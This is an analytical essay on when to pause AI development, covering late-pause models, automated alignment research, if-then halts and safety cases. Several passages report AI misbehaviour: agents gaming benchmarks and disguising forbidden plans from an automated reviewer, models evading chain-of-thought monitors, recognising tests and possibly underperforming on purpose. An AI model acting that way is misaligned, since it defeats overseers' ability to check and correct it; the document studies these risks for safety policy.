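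In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months. For a 50% risk it is 1.3 years, and for 80% it is three years. (These runs also assume a 3% yearly discount on the future, a life after AGI that is twice as good, and some dislike of gambling with years of life.) The first two answers come almost directly from Bostrom's assumption that safety progress slows after 3.6 months and again after 1.3 years. He builds the advantage of pausing late into the model, and gives sensible reasons for it but no measurements.

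Even on his schedule, the advantage does not last. After 16 months, safety work is back to roughly its pace before AGI, and after a little over six years it is slower. Someone who could stop AI for ten years and cared only about reducing the risk would therefore do best to pause for some of those years before AGI. This matters for people like Lifland, who think making AI safe enough will take many years. The schedule favours a late pause most strongly for those who expect a pause of only a year or so.

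The same schedule can also justify speeding up. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker accelerate AGI, the best plan in the five-year scenario with a 20% risk today is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch comes four years earlier than if AGI arrived on time, and its risk is about 10.5% instead of 8.2%. People alive today benefit because fewer of them die before the launch.

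Bostrom leaves out future generations, and many people who also give weight to them would reject that trade. He had planned a second analysis aimed at reducing the risk of extinction, but set it aside. In his models, a long wait is harmful because living people die during it. If the ordinary death rate fell to 1/1400 as soon as AGI existed, the best pause in the five-year scenario, with a 50% risk today, would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1. Bostrom thinks deaths are more likely to rise around that time, for instance because nearly general AI helps someone make a biological weapon. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for an 80% risk would shrink from three years to 1.3. These systems would already exist during a late pause, so it carries a risk that an early pause avoids.

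He draws no policy recommendations from these results, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. But he thinks a pause of a given length probably helps most at a late stage, and he finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for such a pause.

### Learning from tests during the pause

A late pause could also help people find out how dangerous the system is. In a third model, Bostrom supposes that the risk when AGI arrives is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. The chance that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment. After each result, the decision-maker updates the odds and either launches or keeps waiting.

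These tests are crude and infrequent. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass barely helps researchers tell them apart. A pass is better evidence against an 80% risk, because such a system passes only two times in ten. At the assumed rates, researchers run two tests in the first seven months and a third after about a year and a half.

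Even so, the tests help in all eight scenarios. In the five-year scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to three and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI is available immediately, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Because the model counts deaths during the wait, launching sooner after good results can be worth a little extra risk.

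The model depends on dangerous systems failing tests more often than safe ones. This assumption fails if dangerous systems recognise tests and behave well during them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, the developer's safety report, in which OpenAI reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, passing would not be evidence of safety, and a decision-maker who did not realise this would launch too soon.

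### How much AI systems already help

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) directly tested whether AI can do safety research. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

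Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

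The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further tests still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents found a better one for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

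In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the same ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The trial is close to what a late pause would require, because one AI system helped make a stronger one safe, but the gap in ability was very small.

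A pause in 2023 would have left researchers without these assistants, which supports waiting at least until the assistants appeared. But that was before AGI, whereas Bostrom's burst begins after it. Researchers would already have the assistants' help in a pause that started today. The success on larger models also suggests that some lessons from weak systems carry over to stronger ones, at least for familiar failures and modest differences in size.

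Agents do much worse when nobody can give them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and separate credit for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

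The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found a few of the minor results interesting but rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers found basic flaws in the design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

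Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models. The study is good evidence of what agents lacked in mid-2026, but only weak evidence that AGI will lack the same things.

Even if AGI does have the missing judgment, people would still have to check its work, and much of alignment research has no benchmark for whether a conclusion is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such questions can contain systematic errors that nobody notices, and that developers may deploy a misaligned system as a result. Training agents on human approval is not enough, because people can approve a wrong answer. The paper describes how developers could instead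 train agents on questions that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, or find better ways to check the hard ones, for example by dividing them into smaller parts. Both are open problems that researchers can work on before dangerous systems exist, and if they succeed, a later pause would be more useful.

Chen and colleagues found that agents sometimes cheated even on questions with a benchmark, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable system might.

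### Whether stronger systems are easier to study

Bostrom's burst also requires researchers to learn quickly from the system they have. One way is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the chain of thought to detect what GPT-6 Astra was doing in its system card for the model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

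OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors, mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try. It saw no evidence that the models hid messages inside ordinary text. In the tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions, but researchers were less able to confirm from its reasoning that it was behaving well.

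The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning looks like. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can give it more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

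This weakens the case for a burst but does not overturn it. Researchers in a late pause would have the system that matters, and although they would have a poorer view of its reasoning, they could still watch its actions and examine its internal computations. The decline also supports the late-pause argument in one respect, because OpenAI had to train Astra before it could measure how much harder Astra's reasoning had become to monitor.

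### The same systems speed up capability research

The main objection to waiting for AI assistance is that a system that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more. Developers can easily measure whether a model writes better code or solves more problems, and AI agents are best at work they can measure. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took only half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

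Developers already use models this way. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and that it is the first model with that rating the company has released to outside users.

Supporters of a late pause can reply that this is why a pause is needed. During the pause, developers can use AI systems for safety research without also doing capability research.

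Suppose the final stretch before AI becomes dangerous would take 12 months at today's pace, but AI assistants make safety research three times as fast and capability research six times as fast. The stretch then lasts two months and includes six months' worth of safety work at today's pace. A six-month pause at the end adds another 18 months' worth, while the same pause before the assistants exist adds six. The late pause adds three times as much safety work, however much the assistants speed up capability research.

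The reply works only if capability research stops. A cap on large training runs would not be enough, because AI systems could keep finding better training methods and add to the overhang. Faster capability research also makes a late pause harder to time. In the example, it shrinks the window for starting the pause from 12 months to two. If a country has less than a one-in-three chance of starting a late pause in time, planning one will produce less safety work on average than an early pause it is certain to carry out.

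The threefold gain is probably also too high. The 2026 experiments suggest that AI helps much more with some parts of safety research than with others. If assistants tripled the speed of half the work and left the other half unchanged, and researchers needed both halves, the research overall would go only 1.5 times as fast. A six-month late pause would then produce nine months' worth of work, and the country would need at least a two-in-three chance of starting it in time to match the early pause. This comparison includes only the research lost by missing the pause, but a missed pause could also mean that a dangerous system is already running.

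## How a halt triggered by dangerous abilities is meant to work

A late pause helps only if it starts in time. An if-then halt is meant to settle when the pause will start before anyone has to stop work. It begins when tests find a named dangerous ability and the necessary safeguards are missing.

### From a named ability to a halt

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The dangerous ability in his example is advising a novice on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model has the ability if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

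He calls an ability of this kind a tripwire. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he looks for abilities that might emerge fairly soon, could do enormous damage without safeguards, and would need safeguards that are hard to build. His rough standard is a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Skill at fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their detection after the first incidents. His six candidates are helping a novice make a weapon of mass destruction, helping a state's weapons programme, strengthening a state's hacking operations, finding or exploiting software flaws much faster, making professional persuasion far cheaper, and automating AI research.

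The developer then has to say which safeguards the ability requires. In the weapons example, the developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and make it very unlikely that terrorists will obtain the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The weights need protecting because a thief could use them to retrain the model to stop refusing.

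Testing for the ability is difficult. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that. Researchers could instead have people work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, but this is slow and expensive. Most testers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. If it answers badly, it would probably be a poor adviser, but testers learn much less from good answers, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

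Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeds, no practical test could show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and he thinks the developer should act as though the model may well have it.

The trigger should go off before a model reaches the tripwire. Developers can leave this safety buffer by acting when tests suggest that the ability is near. They also have to repeat the tests as models improve. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework required tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. Testers would first train the model further to bring out its dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

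When a model shows a dangerous ability that was set as a trigger, the developer checks its safeguards. A team that specialises in breaking safeguards might attack the model for a while, and if the team fails, the safeguards pass and work continues. If the safeguards fall short, the developer stops making more capable models until they pass. The same standard determines when the halt starts and ends, but it doesn't set how long the halt will last. Improving security might take months, while the safeguards needed for an ability that could cause human extinction might depend on advances in basic science that nobody can schedule.

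### Policies and promises since 2023

The last point comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the original proposal for companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was then called ARC Evals. A responsible scaling policy states what level of ability a developer can handle with its present protections, and when it would have to stop building stronger models. METR wanted each policy to specify limits, protections, tests, the response to a bad result, and how outsiders could check that the company was following the policy.

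Besides biological weapons, METR gave the example of a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. People might be unable to shut down such a model once it had spread. If a developer found this ability before its security was strong enough, it would confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy, as AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* recounts. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. The policy defined four AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter precautions than the one below, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not meet them in time, though it weakened this promise in 2026.

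Karnofsky supported these policies even though he would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause. He doubted that a large coalition would form behind one, because many people thought the danger was distant or manageable. People who agreed on some conditions for stopping could revise them later, and he thought the most valuable part was their agreement that a pause needs preparation.

By mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of their own, and that May, around the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do something similar. In the text, as quoted by Carnegie Endowment, the companies agree to set thresholds for intolerable risks with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

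The companies' documents vary more than that promise suggests. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each model's risk from low to critical after taking safeguards into account. The company could release models rated medium or below and continue developing those rated high or below. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. Under both versions, a model can pass a serious danger threshold without a halt in development. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the updated framework as the foundation of its approach. Three months later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed to go beyond that framework.

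Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the company more discretion. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further release or development or add protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. Reaching a warning level could therefore lead to more testing and no halt. The framework also let the company decide case by case which safeguards to apply to each ability, so outsiders could not know in advance which safeguards would count as inadequate.

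### Why supporters prefer it

An if-then halt puts little burden on developers if the danger is far away. Ben, the forecaster who expects catastrophic AI in about 2040, can therefore sign the same commitment as Ana, who expects it in the spring of 2028. The halt begins soon if Ana is right, but if Ben is, developers pay for tests and some preparation without losing years of progress.

A conditional pause doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing. The participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate who favoured this kind of pause thought most people could accept the principle of not building a very dangerous system, and that opposition would shrink as the condition became more obviously tied to harm. The participant also expected people to become more willing to pause as evidence of danger accumulated, which might make a later pause longer.

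A commitment to halt can change what companies do long before they have to halt. Anthropic said it had to expand its security and testing teams quickly if it was to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its third safety level. Karnofsky also hoped companies would learn which tests and safeguards worked, so that governments could write better rules. In 2024 he thought laws based on tested practices might be possible in as little as two years.

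Finally, a halt creates no overhang until it starts. If it starts only when needed and ends when the safeguards are ready, chips and methods have less time to accumulate than they would during a long early pause. But each month of a late halt builds up roughly as much unused capacity as a month of an early one, and developers then put that capacity to use on systems already close to the dangerous level. A policy that allows them to resume therefore also has to limit how far they may advance before the next test. The debate participant expected overhang to matter less later because progress would have slowed by then, but so far it has sped up. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of task AI can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019.

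### Whether the halt comes in time

An if-then halt succeeds only if developers can respond before progress carries them across the safety buffer. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger level the day after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The condition is

*I* + *A* + *S* < *n* × *d*

- *I* is the interval between tests.
- *A* is the time needed to analyse the results.
- *S* is the time needed to decide on a halt and carry it out.
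- *n* is the size of the safety buffer, in doublings of the ability.
- *d* is the time that one doubling takes.

If developers test every three months, analyse the results for a month, and need two more months to decide and shut down, a halt can begin up to six months after systems reach the trigger. If the buffer is two doublings, danger begins when the ability reaches four times its level at the trigger. That takes eight months if the ability doubles every four months, as some later estimates of METR's measure suggest. A halt that takes the full six months would therefore begin two months before the danger point, with the ability at about 2.8 times its level at the trigger.

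At 89 days per doubling, the same buffer lasts 178 days, slightly less than six months, so the halt comes about five days too late. The table shows how much the result depends on the buffer and on how often tests are run. Negative numbers mean that the danger arrives before the halt.

| Doubling time | Safety buffer | Months to cross it | Months to spare, testing every 3 months | Months to spare, testing monthly |
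|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 doubling | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 4 months | 2 doublings | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 89 days | 1 doubling | 2.9 | −3.1 | −1.1 |
| 89 days | 2 doublings | 5.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 89 days | 3 doublings | 8.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The three-month interval is close to what OpenAI's 2023 rule, which called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, would produce today. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier for a world without a pause, it doubles in about three months. Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold increase between tests, which would take about six months and use up the whole 178-day buffer before anyone saw the results. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's shorter interval because the risk might change within a threefold increase in compute or less.

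Parts of the response can be much faster than in this example. For misbehaviour during training, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. If the apparent breach is serious and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. That is an impressive standard for shutting down a single run, but it is much less useful for a trigger based on ability, because a model may become able to design a weapon without doing anything that looks alarming. And if a government has to order several companies to stop, two months for the decision looks optimistic.

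The obvious remedy is a larger buffer, but that would also halt more models that would have been harmless, and METR worried from the start about tests that constantly raise false alarms. At 89 days per doubling, a trigger set eight doublings below the danger level would start the halt about 17 months before the danger arrived, even if the response took the full six months, so it would in effect be an early pause.

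The calculation also assumes the size of the buffer is known. METR's measure tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, and nobody has established the task length at which a model becomes catastrophically dangerous. Developers who believe they have two doublings may have one, and in the table one doubling never leaves time to spare. If an ability appears suddenly, there may be no usable buffer.

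### Who sets the trigger, and who has to prove what

Many people who want an early pause distrust the arrangement because the developers, who have an obvious interest in avoiding a halt, choose the triggers, run most of the tests and judge the results. The forum post on OpenAI's 2023 framework supported the general approach but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds before finishing the document.

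Karnofsky and METR largely accept this criticism of voluntary policies. Both wanted outside auditors and regulation, and Karnofsky wrote that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. They defended voluntary policies as a first version that companies could adopt quickly. That is a fair defence of starting with them in 2023, but it gets weaker each year that passes without regulation.

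Competition also makes a halt harder to rely on. METR suggested that a policy might let a developer continue past its own limits if competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Without such a clause, the most cautious company might stop while the others carried on, but the clause makes the halt least dependable in a close race near the danger level, which is the situation the commitment is for.

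A deeper disagreement is over the burden of proof. Under an if-then commitment, development continues unless a test reveals danger, even if nobody knows whether the model is safe. Pause advocates think that uncertainty should be a reason to stop. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out entirely that a model has a tripwire ability, and that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

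His answer is to use the tests to shift part of the burden of proof onto developers. If they may treat a model as safe only after it fails an easy test, then a model that passes can't be treated as safe, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The participant in the 2023 debate similarly suggested halting as soon as an AI agent passed ten or more of the tasks in ARC Evals' test of self-copying and survival. A low trigger like this greatly reduces the chance of stopping too late, but it also means stopping for some harmless models. It doesn't help with an ability that no one thought to test for.

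*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises the possibility that developers have already passed reasonable triggers for a pause. It describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now, as that commitment would have required.

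A supporter can reply that the 2020 trigger would have been a poor one, since models have shown such behaviour in tests without being able to cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky himself warned in 2024 that the commitments of the time might later look ill-conceived. I doubt that reply would satisfy the post's author. If people discard each trigger once a model reaches it, the commitment never binds anyone. Revisions that sometimes tightened the triggers and sometimes loosened them would be better evidence that developers were learning than revisions that always allowed them to continue.

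*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* describes a treaty built on if-then commitments and includes an objection to the whole approach, which is that it may amount to a plan to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". METR edited its 2023 proposal a month after publication because readers feared that people would think it favored conditional halts over an immediate pause, even a global and reliable one. METR's staff had differing views on that question. So at least some supporters of if-then halts see them as the best commitment they can get, and would accept an early pause if one were available.

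### A safety case before training

OpenAI proposed a different default in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release, so a developer would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train. Anthropic, which has sketched such arguments, says a full case could run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

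An if-then halt lets training continue until someone finds a reason to stop, whereas a safety case requires training to stop until someone gives a good enough reason to continue. If the analysis takes three months, training waits, and systems do not use up the safety buffer in the meantime. A slow review therefore costs the developer money but reduces public safety much less than it would under an if-then halt. An approved run still carries some danger, because a model can gain abilities that the safety case did not anticipate.

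OpenAI's guidelines try to deal with this. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review each case, and that any of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which such recognition would block progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the release of models or their use inside the company.

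How much this rule differs from an if-then halt depends on the standard of proof. If reviewers demanded the confidence that regulators expect of a nuclear power station, probably no frontier run could begin, and the rule would amount to an immediate pause. If they accepted the absence of alarming test results, it would work much like an if-then halt with more documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says that new behaviour at each level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its managers would also decide whether its own runs were safe, so the objection about developers setting their own triggers still applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would be a vast improvement on existing practice.

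*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to the public. Twelve days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed common thresholds for the industry, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that one of the measures would be perplexity, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A threshold on perplexity could take effect before anyone had found a specific dangerous ability. OpenAI said its own pause in September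 had put it at a competitive disadvantage, so it wants rivals to adopt the same standards.

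## Whether the trigger would fire in time if abilities appear suddenly

The timing condition for an if-then halt assumes that an ability grows at a steady rate and that tests measure it correctly, but either assumption could be wrong. An ability can jump from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Testers can fail to draw out an ability the model has, or the model can perform differently because it detects that it is being tested. The test can also be too easy to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. A jump uses up the safety buffer faster than planned, while measurement errors hide how much of it is already gone.

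### How steady progress can produce a jump

The dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted this improvement.

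In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can show a sharp jump even while the probability the model assigns to each correct piece of text rises smoothly.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before. (The steps are independent, and the model gets no second tries.)

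| Model | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.6% |
| Second | 80% | 11% |
| Third | 90% | 35% |
| Fourth | 95% | 60% |

An ability seems to appear almost suddenly when evaluators score only the whole task. If they had also scored the steps, they would have seen steady improvement and could have forecast the result.

Schaeffer's argument makes jumps easier to predict, but it doesn't make them less dangerous. If an attack on a computer network works only when every step succeeds, an attacker may get nothing from a weak model and a great deal from a stronger one. Testers can anticipate such a jump by measuring progress through the steps, but only if they know what the steps are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with a simulated 32-step attack, recording the average number of steps a model completes as well as how often it finishes.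 A model with a 95% chance of success at each step would finish such an attack in 19% of attempts, and one with a 98% chance would finish in 52%.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) confirms that smoother scoring removes the jump for some of the abilities Wei and colleagues listed. It also describes another explanation: larger models are better at using examples in a prompt, and extra training makes them better at following instructions.

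But some jumps seem to happen inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined language models of five sizes, each trained from ten random starting points. Abilities appeared sharply, at unpredictable moments in training, when a model learned which parts of the text to draw on for a task. Earlier work it cites found that models differing only in their random starting point tended either to solve a task reliably or to fail it entirely. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

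If this also happens in frontier models, a developer could repeat a training run whose model passed its safety tests and get a model with a dangerous ability the first one lacked. However, the largest model in the experiments had only 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the result is weak evidence about much larger systems.

### Smooth on average, abrupt on particular tests

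Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that performance is predictable in general but can emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly" on a specific task (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Measurements from 2026 fit that description fairly well.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points correspond to one doubling of the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. At 15 points a year, that length doubles every four months, which agrees with several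 direct estimates.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, rose abruptly. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a developer had set a trigger at 10% on a test like this one, Sol would have stayed just below it and Astra would have scored about six times the threshold.

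ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" and offers a partial explanation. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, so its score tends to be either low or high. A percentage on such a test also has no fixed relation to danger, so nobody can tell from the two scores how much more harm Astra could do than a model that scored 0.5%.

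AISI found something between a smooth trend and a jump when it tested models' hacking skills. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would have cut a safety buffer of two doublings from 16 months to about nine. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

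Developers' records of everyday work show a more gradual rise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so these figures are an imperfect measure of ability. Still, a trigger tied to them would probably have given several months' notice.

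### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a model after training, including better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. They estimated that most of these methods improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, usually at a small fraction of the cost of training the model. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier for a world without a pause, a fivefold increase equals about seven months of progress. Discovering such a method after a model has passed its tests can therefore use up about seven months of safety buffer without anyone training a new model.

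Simple settings can matter just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why Sol had done so badly at the puzzle games. The standard test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves as the record of play grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester.

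OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra. The model's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it used features that OpenAI had designed for it. ARC Prize now reports scores both with standard software and with the developer's own features, because the first allows a fair comparison between developers and the second shows what a model can do in practice. A trigger should be based on the higher score, since customers, or anyone who stole the model, would choose the better software.

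These results also make the jump on ARC-AGI-3 look less sudden. Sol could already play far better than its official score suggested, so someone who had used the right settings in July would have been less surprised in September.

AISI faces the same choice in its cyber tests. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On its simulated attacks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and thinks performance would probably improve with more. If it removed the limit from the shorter tasks, models would succeed so often that it could no longer calculate a trend. AISI can use the limited test to track progress, but a decision to halt should depend on results without the limit.

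### Models that recognise a test

A test measures a model's dangerous abilities accurately only if the model tries to succeed. If a model could complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognised half of them as tests and failed those on purpose, it would score 30%, and a trigger set at 40% would not fire.

Researchers have good evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and it behaved better when it did so, so part of the improvement might disappear outside tests. The experiment concerned honesty and doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities.

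Testers have also looked for deliberate underperformance. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that the review caught many cases of cheating, which can raise a score. This method is becoming less dependable as models' written reasoning gets harder to monitor.

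The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 show that a low score can be hard to interpret. On Mowshowitz's reading of the system card, OpenAI's own results had changed little since GPT-6 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found improvements on some tests and declines on others. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model detected that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. He has no direct proof, and the evaluators may have measured different skills. But if he is right, OpenAI's tests would be a poor basis for a trigger.

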